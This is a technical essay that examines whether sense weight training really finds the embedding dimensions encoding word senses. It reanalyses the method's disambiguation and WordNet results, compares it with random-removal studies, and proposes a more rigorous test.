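Neither paper gives the values of N, n, α or λ. The penalty in particular could greatly affect how many dimensions end up with low weights.

### Testing the masks on word sense disambiguation

Jiang and colleagues tested the weights by checking whether a WSD system still works without the low-weight dimensions. They first compared four simple systems, all trained on SemCor, using complete vectors. Two are sense-based and compare a test word with the centroid of each sense. The other two are word-based and compare it with the labelled occurrences of the same word, then choose a sense based on the five nearest, or on all of them if SemCor has fewer than five. One system of each kind uses WordNet's first sense for words that don't occur in SemCor. The table gives F1 scores.

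| System | Flair | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based, with WordNet | 63.7 | 63.8 | 67.3 |
| Word-based | 61.4 | 61.5 | 65.2 |
| Sense-based, with WordNet | 60.0 | 63.9 | 59.0 |
| Sense-based | 55.1 | 59.0 | 54.1 |

The BERT vectors here join the last four layers, apparently of the 24-layer model, and the ELMo vectors join both LSTM layers. Jiang and colleagues used the system in the first row for everything that followed because it generally did best.

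The sense-based scores are strangely low. With nearest-centroid classification, Coenen and colleagues scored 71.1 using the smaller BERT, and Peters and colleagues scored 69.0 using ELMo, also with WordNet as a fallback. Jiang and colleagues list the 69.0 next to their own 63.9 but don't explain the difference. Their use of several layers at once may account for some of it, although 12 points is a large gap for BERT. The set-up may have a flaw, which could also affect the masked scores.

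In the masked test, they ranked each sense's dimensions by weight and set the lowest 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% to zero. For the joined BERT vectors, 5% would be about 205 of 4,096 dimensions.

Each sense has its own mask, and the sense of a test word isn't known in advance, so the system tries the masks of all the word's senses that occur in the training data. For a new sentence with *bank*, it applies the financial mask, finds the nearest labelled occurrences and adds up their distances. It does the same with the riverside mask and any others, then keeps the mask with the smallest total.

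The number of attempts varies widely from word to word. Raganato and colleagues counted an average of 10.4 candidate senses for the verbs in the test sets and 4.8 for the nouns. There may be fewer masks than senses, because some senses never occur in SemCor. The method therefore has about twice as many chances with a verb to find a mask that brings some neighbours close, whether or not they have the right sense. Words that fall back on WordNet are unaffected, because no mask can change their answer.

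Here are the results with 5% of the dimensions masked.

| Vectors | Complete | Masked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair-4096 | 63.7 | 62.1 | −1.6 |
| Flair-2048 | 60.5 | 60.7 | +0.2 |
| BERT | 67.3 | 64.5 | −2.8 |
| ELMo, both LSTM layers | 63.8 | 63.0 | −0.8 |
| ELMo-256 | 61.5 | 62.3 | +0.8 |
| ELMo-512 | 62.7 | 63.0 | +0.3 |
| ELMo-1024 | 62.5 | 63.4 | +0.9 |

Four of the seven scores rose, by at most 0.9 points, and three fell, by up to 2.8. On average, the scores fell by 0.4 points. If they cover all 7,253 test words, the largest gain is about 65 more correct answers, and the largest loss, BERT's, is about 200 fewer. The masks come from a random search, so a second run would produce somewhat different ones, but Jiang and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

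They conclude that masking "does not hurt the performance too much". That is fair for most rows in the table, but it understates the loss for BERT. BERT's complete vectors were the only ones there to beat the most-frequent-sense baseline of 64.8, and masking 5% of their dimensions eliminated that lead.

### Where the gain of 3 points comes from

The different figure in the paper's abstract, that masking "can improve it by 3%", is for only the last layer of the 24-layer BERT. Jiang and colleagues also tested each layer separately, and in that model masking 5% of the dimensions raised the score in about half of the layers, including the last ten.

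The tests covered 24 layers of the larger BERT, 12 of the smaller one and 9 across the three versions of ELMo, so the 3-point improvement is the best of 45 results. If masking only added noise, about half of the layers would still improve, and the largest improvement would also be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain why the last ten layers of the larger BERT all improved, but neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so these aren't ten independent tests.

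The smaller BERT showed nearly the opposite pattern. Only its first three layers improved, which Jiang and colleagues say requires further research. In ELMo, the last layer of each version improved at 5%. In two versions, 10% worked better than 5% for the first LSTM layer.

Masking improved each of BERT's last four layers on its own, but it lowered the score by 2.8 points when the four were joined, as in the BERT row of the table. Perhaps the 5% of dimensions with the lowest weights came mostly from one layer, or perhaps the weights are less reliable when the same number of rounds has to cover four times as many dimensions. Jiang and colleagues don't comment on this result. They also don't report a test with random masks, which would help show whether SWT had found anything specific to sense.

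### Distances between senses, before and after

The second test reused the comparison with WordNet that Jiang had applied to PCA. For each group, Jiang and colleagues this time masked every dimension whose weight was below a fixed cut-off. They then averaged the group's masked vectors and correlated the similarities between these averages with WordNet's path similarities. The thesis mentions cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.6, among several tried. A cut-off above zero removes both the dimensions that spoil a group and those that make no difference to it, because the l1 penalty moves the weights of the latter towards zero.

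They included only senses with more than 100 occurrences, a small set of very common ones. The table shows BERT's second-to-last layer, ELMo's last layer, and Flair's only layer.

| Model | Dimensions | Masked, on average | Correlation, complete | Correlation, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 768 | 125 (16%) | 0.268 | 0.263 |
| BERT | 1,024 | 146 (14%) | 0.274 | 0.266 |
| ELMo | 256 | 218 (85%) | 0.285 | 0.304 |
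| ELMo | 512 | 281 (55%) | 0.296 | 0.369 |
| ELMo | 1,024 | 608 (59%) | 0.284 | 0.307 |
| Flair | 2,048 | 670 (33%) | 0.249 | 0.285 |

The correlation rose slightly for ELMo and Flair and fell slightly for BERT. Jiang and colleagues also tested the other ELMo layers and averages over all three. The correlation rose in nine of the 15 combinations and fell in six. The largest drop was 0.03, and the largest gain was 0.10, for the layer average of the smallest ELMo.

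These masks remove a much larger share of dimensions than the 5% removed in the WSD test. In the smallest ELMo, they kept an average of only 38 of 256 dimensions, and which ones they kept varied by sense. If the masks of two senses were unrelated, their centroids would share only about six of the kept dimensions (38 × 38 / 256), and their similarity would depend entirely on those six. The correlation still held up, which suggests that the masks of different senses overlapped more than this, or that the masks of related senses kept similar dimensions. Jiang and colleagues don't report how much the masks overlap.

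They take the stable correlations as evidence that the masked dimensions "do not contribute to the sense group relations", but this test alone doesn't provide enough support for that inference. The correlations were already weak before masking, so masking couldn't lower them much. They also can't be compared with the correlations from the PCA experiment, because the complete vectors of the same BERT layer scored 0.268 here and 0.591 there. Jiang doesn't explain the difference, but the PCA test may have covered a different set of senses. Both the thesis and the 2020 summary acknowledge that path similarity may not match human judgements of how close two senses are.

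Jiang also plotted 20 sense groups of 100 vectors each, from the last layer of the 512-dimension ELMo, before and after masking. The masked groups look tighter and further apart. This is expected, because the plots use linear discriminant analysis, which projects vectors so as to best separate labelled groups, and each group had its own mask. The positions of the zeros alone would help to reveal which group a vector belongs to.

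### Do verbs need more dimensions than nouns?

Jiang and colleagues report that verb senses tend to lose fewer dimensions than other senses, and suggest that this is because a verb sense covers more word forms. The thesis gives *ask*, *inquire* and *enquire* as examples for the sense "inquire about". As evidence, they list how many dimensions fell below the cut-off for this sense, for the adjective *three* and for the noun *man* (an adult male).

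| Model and layer | *ask* | *three* | *man* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-768, second to last | 75 | 208 | 58 |
| BERT-1024, second to last | 40 | 211 | 116 |
| ELMo-256, layer 0 | 78 | 182 | 242 |
| ELMo-256, layer 1 | 78 | 99 | 212 |
| ELMo-256, layer 2 | 241 | 243 | 212 |
| ELMo-512, layer 0 | 103 | 28 | 295 |
| ELMo-512, layer 1 | 144 | 105 | 156 |
| ELMo-512, layer 2 | 334 | 300 | 311 |
| ELMo-1024, layer 0 | 174 | 44 | 331 |
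| ELMo-1024, layer 1 | 60 | 106 | 220 |
| ELMo-1024, layer 2 | 568 | 827 | 708 |
| Flair-2048 | 193 | 862 | 1,883 |

The verb *ask* has the lowest count in only 6 of the 12 rows, *three* in 4 and *man* in 2. By chance, *ask* would be lowest in about 4. There may be a stronger tendency among the senses that Jiang and colleagues don't list, but these examples don't show much of one.

The explanation also doesn't fit the results well. If having many word forms kept the number of lost dimensions low, *three*, which has hardly any, should lose the most. This should be clearest in ELMo's layer 0, where vectors depend only on spelling. But *three* lost the fewest dimensions there in two of the three versions, and *man* lost the most in every version.

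Group size may also affect the dimension counts. The pseudocode adds up the similarities of all pairs in a group instead of averaging them. A group of 100 vectors has 4,950 pairs and a group of ten has 45, so a typical change in the total is far greater in the larger group, while the l1 penalty stays the same. If the program worked this way, the penalty would have less influence in large groups, and fewer of their dimensions would fall below the cut-off. Two senses could then have different counts simply because one is more common in SemCor.

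The number of masked dimensions also varies widely between models for a single sense. *Man* had 92% of its dimensions masked in Flair and 8% in the smaller BERT, so the number depends at least as much on the model as on the word.

### Nothing recognisable in the discarded dimensions

If the low-weight dimensions don't encode sense, they might encode something else, such as grammar or a word's position. To find out, Jiang and colleagues reversed the masks, so that only the discarded dimensions remained. They computed the similarity between pairs of these vectors and looked for anything the words in the 100 most similar pairs had in common, but found no pattern.

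Jiang had inspected complete vectors in the same way earlier in the thesis, with more success. In the scripts of the television series *Friends*, exclamations such as "ahhhhh" and "ohhhhh" dominated the top of the list of similar pairs. A Flair model trained only on the scripts paired words that look alike, such as *preparation* and *presentation*, and ELMo often paired names. Reading such a list can therefore show what a set of vectors has in common, at least when the pattern is this obvious.

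However, a hundred pairs is a small sample, since a single group of 100 vectors contains 4,950 pairs. The discarded dimensions also differ from sense to sense, so they may not share a single kind of information. A classifier trained to predict a verb's tense or its position in the sentence from the discarded dimensions would have been a more sensitive test. Jiang and colleagues didn't try one and left the question to future research.

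## Does a tighter sense group show that the remaining dimensions encode sense?

Sense weight training gives low weights to the dimensions whose removal makes a sense group's vectors more alike. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these dimensions don't help represent the sense and that the remaining ones do. But the algorithm never compares one sense with another. A dimension can vary a lot within a sense and still be the only one that distinguishes that sense from another.

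### A mask that erases the difference between two senses

Suppose a word has two senses, A and B, with two occurrences each.

| Occurrence | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 10 | 3 | 0.5 |
| A, second | 10 | 1 | −0.5 |
| B, first | 10 | −3 | 0.5 |
| B, second | 10 | −1 | −0.5 |

Only dimension 2 separates the senses, because it is positive for A and negative for B. Dimension 1 has the same value everywhere, and dimension 3 takes the same two values in both senses.

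The within-group similarity of A is 102.75 / (√109.25 × √101.25) = 0.977. B is the mirror image of A, so its similarity is the same. The next table shows the effect of masking one dimension in all four vectors. The last column is the average similarity over the four pairs that combine an A with a B.

| Masked dimension | Similarity within each sense | Similarity between the senses |
|---|---|---|
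| none | 0.977 | 0.914 |
| 1 | 0.809 | −0.864 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.916 |

Masking dimension 2 raises the within-group similarity more than masking either of the others, so SWT would give it the lowest weight. But without dimension 2, the first A is identical to the first B and the second A to the second B, so no classifier could separate the groups, even though they are tighter than before.

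SWT would give its highest weight to dimension 1, which is unrelated to sense. Masking that dimension loosens the groups, but doing so would help a cosine-similarity classifier more than any other mask would, because A and B then point in nearly opposite directions.

The size of dimension 1 explains this result. When two vectors share one large component c and differ only slightly elsewhere, their cosine is approximately

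1 − (squared distance between the vectors) / (2c²)

The two A vectors differ by 2 in dimension 2, which gives a penalty of 4/200 = 0.02, and by 1 in dimension 3, which gives a penalty of 0.005. In this situation, SWT ranks the smaller dimensions by how much they vary within the sense. A dimension with a larger numerical range tends to vary more both within and between senses, but SWT penalises it for the variation within senses and ignores the variation between them.

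A better score for a dimension compares the two kinds of variation:

ratio = (variance of the sense averages) / (average variance within a sense)

| Dimension | Between senses | Within senses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Using the ratio, we select dimension 2. Dimension 1 never varies, so we can discard it before computing the ratio. Apart from a constant factor that depends on the number of senses and examples, the ratio is the F statistic from analysis of variance, a standard test of whether groups have different averages.

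If a researcher tested the ratio on each of 768 dimensions at a 5% significance threshold, about 38 would pass by chance, so the researcher would have to confirm the chosen dimensions on new sentences. The ratio also scores one dimension at a time, so it can miss dimensions that are only informative together.

### One dimension can account for most of the cosine

Real models have dimensions like dimension 1 in the example. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine of two vectors u and v into a sum with one term per dimension, where dimension i contributes uᵢvᵢ / (|u||v|). They averaged each dimension's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of words and punctuation marks from Wikipedia.

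In layer 11 of the 12-layer BERT, the average cosine was 0.506. A single dimension supplied 88% of it, and the other 767 supplied about 0.06. If the dominant dimension's share of the squared length is similar in every vector, removing that dimension would lower the average cosine to about 0.11. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one dimension supplied more than 99% of the average cosine. In word2vec, the largest contribution from any one dimension was 3%.

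A large constant would raise all cosines without changing which pairs are most similar. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether these "rogue" dimensions do more than that by removing the top one and correlating the new cosines with the old ones. In BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones, compared with 99.9% in layer 0. So one dimension largely determines which words look similar in that layer. The rogue dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, which is consistent with the bias towards sentence-initial words that Wang and Zhang found.

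Jiang and colleagues also used layer 11 of the smaller BERT when they compared sense groups with WordNet. Their average within-group similarity was 0.497, almost the same as the 0.506 for random pairs. The two figures come from different texts and perhaps different versions of BERT, so comparing them doesn't show whether sense groups are tighter than random pairs. Without a random baseline from the same vectors, 0.497 is not evidence of agreement about sense.

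A rogue dimension could get a high or low weight in SWT for reasons that don't depend on the word's meaning. If its value is nearly constant within a sense group, removing it makes the group much looser, so the dimension gets a high weight for that sense and probably for most others. If its value changes with the word's position, removing it makes the group tighter, so the dimension gets a low weight.

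A simple remedy is to standardise the vectors by subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this brought cosine similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity in almost every layer they tested, apart from BERT's early ones. They first averaged each word's vectors over hundreds of sentences, so they tested words rather than senses.

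Standardising also corrects the result in the toy example. Dimension 1 drops out, and the within-group similarity becomes −0.22. Masking dimension 2 now lowers the similarity to −1, and masking dimension 3 raises it to 1, so SWT would correctly keep dimension 2. This works because standardising gives every dimension a total variance of 1, made up of variance within senses and variance between them. A dimension that varies little within senses must therefore vary a lot between them.

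However, this only works if the averages and standard deviations come from occurrences of the same word. Suppose they come from a whole corpus, and some dimension has an unusual value whenever the word is *bank*. That dimension would make both the financial group and the riverside group tighter, and SWT would give it a high weight for both.

### Groups that share a spelling

Many sense groups consist largely of one word in a few forms, such as *man*, *Man* and *men*. Their vectors are similar partly because they represent the same word. A dimension that identifies the word *man* would help make the group tighter even if it did not help distinguish the sense "adult male" from another sense, such as "piece in a board game".

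ELMo's layer 0 can serve as a check because its vectors depend only on spelling. Jiang and colleagues ran SWT on all of ELMo's layers, for senses with more than 100 occurrences. The table compares layer 0 with the last layer.

| ELMo version | Layer | Dimensions masked, on average | Within-group similarity, complete | Within-group similarity, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0 | 95 | 0.596 | 0.613 |
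| 256 | 2 | 218 | 0.451 | 0.691 |
| 512 | 0 | 136 | 0.596 | 0.605 |
| 512 | 2 | 281 | 0.440 | 0.535 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 179 | 0.593 | 0.595 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 608 | 0.393 | 0.492 |

With complete vectors, all three versions had their tightest sense groups in layer 0, the one layer that cannot distinguish two senses of a word that share a spelling. Masking tightened the groups there too. The financial and riverside groups for *bank* contain copies of the same few vectors in that layer, so any systematic difference between their weights could only come from how often each spelling occurs (*bank*, *banks*, *Bank*) or from synonyms. SWT still masked between 17% and 37% of the dimensions, and in the smallest version the correlation with WordNet rose from 0.120 to 0.160. Tighter groups and a higher correlation with WordNet can therefore both occur where a word's own senses are indistinguishable, so neither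 is enough to show that the remaining dimensions encode sense.

At layer 0, two occurrences with the same spelling have a similarity of exactly 1, so an average of 0.60 means at most about 60% of pairs share a spelling, unless pairs with different spellings have negative similarity on average. The large groups in this test are therefore not just repetitions of one form, though smaller groups could be.

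Jiang tested whether spelling drives similarity, using Flair and ELMo models trained on the *Friends* scripts. The correlation between cosine similarity and edit distance (the number of letter changes needed to turn one word into the other) was 0.0007 for Flair and 0.0015 for ELMo. But almost all pairs of words in a corpus have unrelated spellings, so the correlation over all pairs can be near zero even if similarly spelled words have very similar vectors. In the same thesis, clustering the Flair vectors put *whoever*, *however*, *whenever* and *whatever* in one group, and *talking*, *telling*, *thinking*, *calling* and *taking* in another.

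Comparing senses of one word in one spelling would remove this confound. If every occurrence is the singular noun *bank*, a dimension that identifies the word has the same value in both groups, so its variance ratio is near zero.

### A disambiguation test with little room to fail

Unlike the training objective, the WSD test compares senses, so it could in principle show whether the mask preserved sense information. But even before masking, ELMo scored 63.8, a point below the most-frequent-sense baseline, which Jiang and colleagues mention without giving its score. ELMo's small loss after masking is therefore weak evidence that the mask preserved sense information.

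The nearest-neighbour method makes this worse, because it favours frequent senses even when the vectors contain nothing useful. If 80% of a word's labelled occurrences have the same sense, a majority vote among five picked at random will choose that sense 94% of the time. A mask could therefore destroy much of the information about sense without lowering the score much.

At test time, the system keeps whichever sense's mask brings the neighbours closest. This adds a further problem, because it favours masks that erase differences, including differences between senses. In the toy example, suppose sense A's mask removes dimension 2, sense B's mask removes dimension 3, and a new occurrence of B has the vector (10, −2, 0). If the masks also apply to the labelled vectors, the total cosine distance to all four is 0.17 with B's mask and 0.005 with A's. The system keeps A's mask, although it makes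 the two senses identical, and the vote is a tie.

### What random masks would show

SWT's evaluation lacks a control with random masks of the same size, put through the same test-time selection. If random masks lower the score by about as much as SWT's masks, the small losses show that the vectors tolerate missing dimensions, and the weights don't indicate which dimensions encode sense.

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) ran a similar control in a different setting. They looked for dimensions with extreme values in the parameters that rescale and shift each layer's output, and found two in the 12-layer BERT, numbers 308 and 381. They then set the parameters for those two dimensions to zero in every layer and measured BERT's loss in recovering hidden words, where lower is better.

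| Dimensions disabled throughout BERT | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 2.30 |
| one other dimension, average | 2.31 |
| the more damaging outlier | 3.33 |
| two random dimensions, average of 1,000 draws | 2.31 |
| both outliers | 4.53 |

A loss of 2.30 corresponds to a typical probability of about 10% for the correct word, and 4.53 to about 1%. The random draws make it clear that the rise to 4.53 comes from removing these two dimensions in particular, rather than from removing just any two dimensions from BERT.

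These dimensions matter to the running model, but that doesn't mean they encode meaning. Kovaleva and colleagues also disabled both before fine-tuning BERT on eight language tasks. Scores then fell by at most 2.9 points, compared with up to 44.1 when they disabled them afterwards, so BERT could evidently learn to do without them. Copies of the same BERT model from two software repositories had their outliers in different positions, so a dimension's number identifies it only within one copy. When Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed single dimensions in the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, the ones that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect on the predictions, which suggests that a dimension's effect on similarity is a poor guide to its effect on the model.

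### Half the dimensions can go

In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested random removal on text embeddings, which represent a whole sentence or passage with one vector. They used six encoders on 14 retrieval tasks and 12 classification tasks. In each of ten runs, they removed a random half of the dimensions. The table gives the average share of the original score that remained.

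| Encoder | Retrieval | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 97.7% | 96.6% |
| Contriever | 87.3% | 95.4% |
| E5-large | 95.9% | 97.7% |
| E5-Mistral | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| Sentence-T5 | 95.9% | 97.8% |

The retrieval figure for E5-Mistral comes from smaller versions of the tasks. The paper's abstract gives the loss as below 10%, which is true of every figure here except Contriever's on retrieval.

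SWT's results look weak by comparison. Masking 5% of the dimensions of the joined BERT vectors lowered the WSD score by 4.2%. Removing a random half of the dimensions lowered most of these encoders' scores by about that much or less. Those scores come from tasks other than disambiguation, so this doesn't prove that random masks would have done better than SWT's, but it shows why they need to be tested.

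Takeshita and colleagues also removed dimensions one at a time. Removing any one of 430 of E5-large's 1,024 dimensions raised the classification score, as did removing any one of 398 of Contriever's 768. It may therefore not be unusual for a small mask to slightly improve a score, as SWT's 5% mask did in about half of the larger BERT's layers.

These "degrading dimensions" have tiny individual effects. For E5-large, all the scores lay between about 0.7140 and 0.7146. If most dimensions had no real effect, noise alone would make the score appear to improve when many of them were removed. Removing all the degrading dimensions together raised Sentence-T5's retrieval score, which suggests that some of the effects are real, provided that the data used to find the dimensions differed from the data used for the final score.

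Rogue dimensions don't explain the robustness. In five of the six encoders, removing them had about the same effect as removing an equal number of other dimensions. "Matryoshka" training, which some encoders use, doesn't explain it either. It optimises the first 64, 128 or more dimensions to work on their own, so that users can shorten the vectors. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026), in *To MRL or not to MRL*, trained pairs of encoders with and without it, starting from BERT, RoBERTa and T5. The encoders trained without it did as well or better until about 80% of the dimensions were gone. These tests always cut dimensions from the end of the vector, so the choice of dimensions was not strictly random.

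### How much redundancy depends on the task

Some tasks need very few dimensions. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, tested encoders that receive an instruction along with the text. The encoder gte-Qwen2 scored 76.3 on classification with just the first two of its 3,584 dimensions, slightly more than E5-large scored with all 1,024 of its dimensions. Choosing dimensions at random gave similar results.

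Retrieval and sentence similarity needed more dimensions, and performance on them declined steadily as dimensions were removed. Both tasks depend on fine differences between vectors, as does disambiguating *bank* by finding the labelled sentence that uses it most similarly. Word sense disambiguation may therefore tolerate less removal than classifying film reviews as good or bad.

In *Few Dimensions are Enough*, Fukuhata and Kano (2025) fine-tuned all of BERT on one task at a time, then kept only two of the 768 dimensions of the final vector representing the whole text. They tried many random pairs of dimensions and chose the one that scored best on validation data. The test scores below are accuracies, except for the sentence similarity score, which is a correlation multiplied by 100.

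| Task | All 768 dimensions | Best two |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 94.8 | 94.2 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 90.1 | 89.0 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 88.8 | 86.1 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 83.2 | 75.1 |

Good sets weren't hard to find. There are about 75 million ways to choose three dimensions out of 768, and the best of 75 random choices scored 94.3 on sentiment. But fine-tuning probably creates much of this redundancy, since it trains the final vector to encode a single decision. When Fukuhata and Kano left BERT's layers unchanged and trained only two new layers on top, the sentiment score with all dimensions was only 78.4. Two dimensions were enough for sentiment, but that doesn't suggest two would be enough for the senses of *bank*, because SWT works on vectors from models without fine-tuning.

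Removing dimensions can do much more harm when a model generates text. Takeshita and colleagues removed half the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B's last hidden vectors, which it uses to predict each next word. Its accuracy fell from 68% to 58% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and from 76% to about 1% on the GSM8K arithmetic problems. In *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024) studied the output embeddings of GPT-2 and similar models, which are the fixed vectors used to score possible next words. They could remove over 30% of the dimensions with little change in the generated text. However, they removed the least important dimensions first, so their result doesn't show what random removal would do.

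A score can also stay stable when a model fails the task completely. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, the halved Llama kept 96.5% of its score and a halved Qwen model kept 99.9%. But both scored exactly 50.07, whichever half of the vector was missing. A system that never answered would get the same score, because 50.07% of the test's questions have no answer. ELMo's WSD results have the same weakness, because a system that always picks the most frequent sense would beat them.

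Averages can also hide changes in individual cases. Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026), in *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, reduced the 384 dimensions of the sentence encoder MiniLM to 64, keeping the directions with the most variance. On average, a sentence kept only about half of its ten nearest neighbours, but a sentiment classifier's answers rarely changed. SWT's disambiguation test relies on the five nearest neighbours, so ELMo's average loss of 0.8 points could be the net result of hundreds of new errors and almost as many new correct answers.

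These random-removal studies make redundancy a plausible explanation for SWT's results, but none of them tested word senses. Confirming that explanation would require running the same WSD test with random masks.

### The best case for SWT

In SWT, the correlation with WordNet rose more often than it fell after training, even though each sense had its own mask. The training objective only makes each group tighter, so it can't explain this result, which is some evidence that the remaining dimensions encode sense. Related senses may keep related dimensions, but part of speech or shared spellings could produce the same pattern.

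The masks also came from SemCor, while the WSD scores came from other texts, so the improvements in the last ten layers of the larger BERT aren't simply a result of fitting the test sentences.

Ignoring separation needn't always lead to the wrong answer. If the dimensions that vary most within a sense mostly track nuisances such as position, removing them makes the differences between senses easier to see. SWT fails when the same dimensions vary strongly both within and between senses. Computing both variances for every dimension of the SemCor vectors would show how often this happens.

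### A convincing test

A better experiment would need labelled sentences for words with at least two well-attested senses, say 40 examples of each, in the same spelling and part of speech. SemCor has too few for most words, so this would take additional data. The procedure could be as follows:

1. Divide the sentences into training and test sets by document, so that similar sentences from one text don't end up in both.
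2. Standardise the vectors, using averages and standard deviations from the word's training sentences.
3. Score every dimension with SWT and, separately, with the variance ratio. Combine the SWT weights for a word's senses into one ranking, so that each word has a single mask and the system has nothing to choose at test time.
4. Remove 5%, 20%, 50% and 80% of the dimensions, starting with the lowest scores. Repeat this starting with the highest scores, and again with 1,000 random masks of each size.
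5. Classify the test sentences by the nearest centroid, and average the accuracy over senses. Always choosing the frequent sense of a two-sense word then scores 50%.

If SWT finds sense dimensions, removing the dimensions with low weights should do less damage than at least 95% of the random masks, and removing those with high weights should do more damage than at least 95% of the masks. The second prediction matters more, because redundancy can make almost any removal look harmless. SWT should also do about as well as the variance ratio, which takes far less computation.

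Two further runs would check the set-up for mistakes. One shuffles the sense labels of each word's training sentences before computing the weights, which should eliminate any advantage over random masks. The other uses ELMo's layer 0, which gives every occurrence of a spelling the same vector, so accuracy for a two-sense word has to be 50% whatever the mask. Repeating SWT with different random seeds would show whether it gives the same dimensions high weights each time.

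## Is sense carried by single dimensions or by directions across many?

Sense weight training and the variance ratio both score one dimension at a time. This is reasonable only if a model stores information in single dimensions. If a sense lies along a direction that combines many dimensions, a list of the best dimensions may reflect little more than the choice of axes.

### Rotation changes the dimensions but not the similarities

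Take the four invented vectors for *ask* from earlier, where dimension 1 differs by sense and dimension 2 by the form of the verb. Rotating a point (x, y) by 45 degrees around the origin moves it to

((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2)

| Occurrence | Original vector | Rotated vector |
|---|---|---|
| request, past tense | (1, 5) | (−2.83, 4.24) |
| request, base form | (1, −5) | (4.24, −2.83) |
| question, past tense | (−1, 5) | (−4.24, 2.83) |
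| question, base form | (−1, −5) | (2.83, −4.24) |

Rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so the two requests have a similarity of −0.92 in both columns, and nearest-centroid classification gives the same answers.

The rotation does change the single dimensions, though. In the original vectors, the sign of dimension 1 separates the senses. In the rotated ones, the requests have the values −2.83 and 4.24 in dimension 1 and the questions have −4.24 and 2.83, so no threshold separates them. The variance ratio is only 0.04 in both dimensions. The result of SWT would also change. With the original vectors, masking dimension 2 raises the similarity of the two requests to 1 and masking dimension 1 lowers it to −1, so SWT would keep dimension 1. With the rotated vectors, masking either dimension lowers the similarity to −1, so SWT would not favor either one.

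The two rotated numbers still encode the sense, because their sum is 1.41 for both requests and −1.41 for both questions. A method that can use directions finds the sense in either column, but a method that scores each dimension separately finds it only in the first. BERT's 768 dimensions could resemble either column.

### Are a transformer's dimensions special?

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and contextual embeddings come from this stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why its dimensions should have no special meaning. Layers read from the stream and write to it through matrices of learned weights, so one could rotate the stream, adjust every matrix to undo the rotation, and get a model with the same outputs but entirely different dimensions. If training picked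 the axes arbitrarily, a typical feature would put about 1/√d of its magnitude into each of d dimensions, which is 3.6% for BERT's 768. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, also see little reason to expect features of the residual stream to line up with single dimensions.

Other parts of a transformer do have natural axes. The small network inside each layer applies a nonlinear function to each of its internal numbers separately, so rotating those numbers would change the result. Layer normalisation is the main exception in the stream, because after rescaling the whole vector it multiplies each dimension by its own learned factor.

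In practice, the dimensions of the stream are far from interchangeable. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with 200 million parameters and found that, in a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once on a batch of text. They also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for numbers from a bell curve and higher when extreme values are common. If the axes were arbitrary, the numbers in a vector should have a kurtosis of about 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the vectors were randomly rotated.

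To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues changed one part of the model at a time. Replacing layer normalisation with a version that treats all axes alike didn't remove the extreme values. Rounding errors weren't the cause either, because rotating the trained model barely changed its predictions. They also trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers. These learned just as well as the ordinary model, but the kurtosis of their streams was almost exactly 3. Transformers therefore don't need special dimensions to work, and something in ordinary training produces them.

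The main suspected cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm. Like AdaGrad, it gives every weight its own step size, so it treats the existing axes differently from other directions. Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training a model of 12 million parameters on simple stories. They reproduced the effect with Adam, but it disappeared with plain gradient descent, which uses a single step size for all weights.

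Devlin and colleagues trained BERT with Adam, so its dimensions are probably not arbitrary either. But extreme values in a few dimensions don't show that the other 700 or so each have a meaning, let alone that any of them encodes a sense of *bank*. The only way to find out is to compare the dimensions with labelled data.

### Choosing dimensions for tense and number

In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) looked for the smallest set of dimensions from which a classifier can predict a grammatical property such as tense. Trying every set is impossible, and even adding the most helpful dimension one at a time would mean training about 38,400 classifiers to choose 50 of BERT's dimensions.

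They avoided the retraining by assuming that the vectors for each value of the property, such as past or present, follow a bell curve in 768 dimensions. Such a curve has an average μ and a table Σ of how the dimensions vary together. The probability of a value v given a vector h is then proportional to

p(v) × N(h; μ_v, Σ_v)

where p(v) is how common the value is and N is the height of the curve at h. To get the classifier for dimensions 3 and 17 alone, one simply takes the entries for those two dimensions from μ and Σ. A single round of training therefore covers every possible set.

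The study compared the last layer of a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, across 36 languages and grammatical properties including tense, number, gender, case and person. About 35 of BERT's 768 dimensions were enough to capture most of what the classifier could learn about a property, against about 10 for fastText. Accuracy with 50 dimensions was about as high as with the full vector. For English tense, two of BERT's dimensions largely separated past from present.

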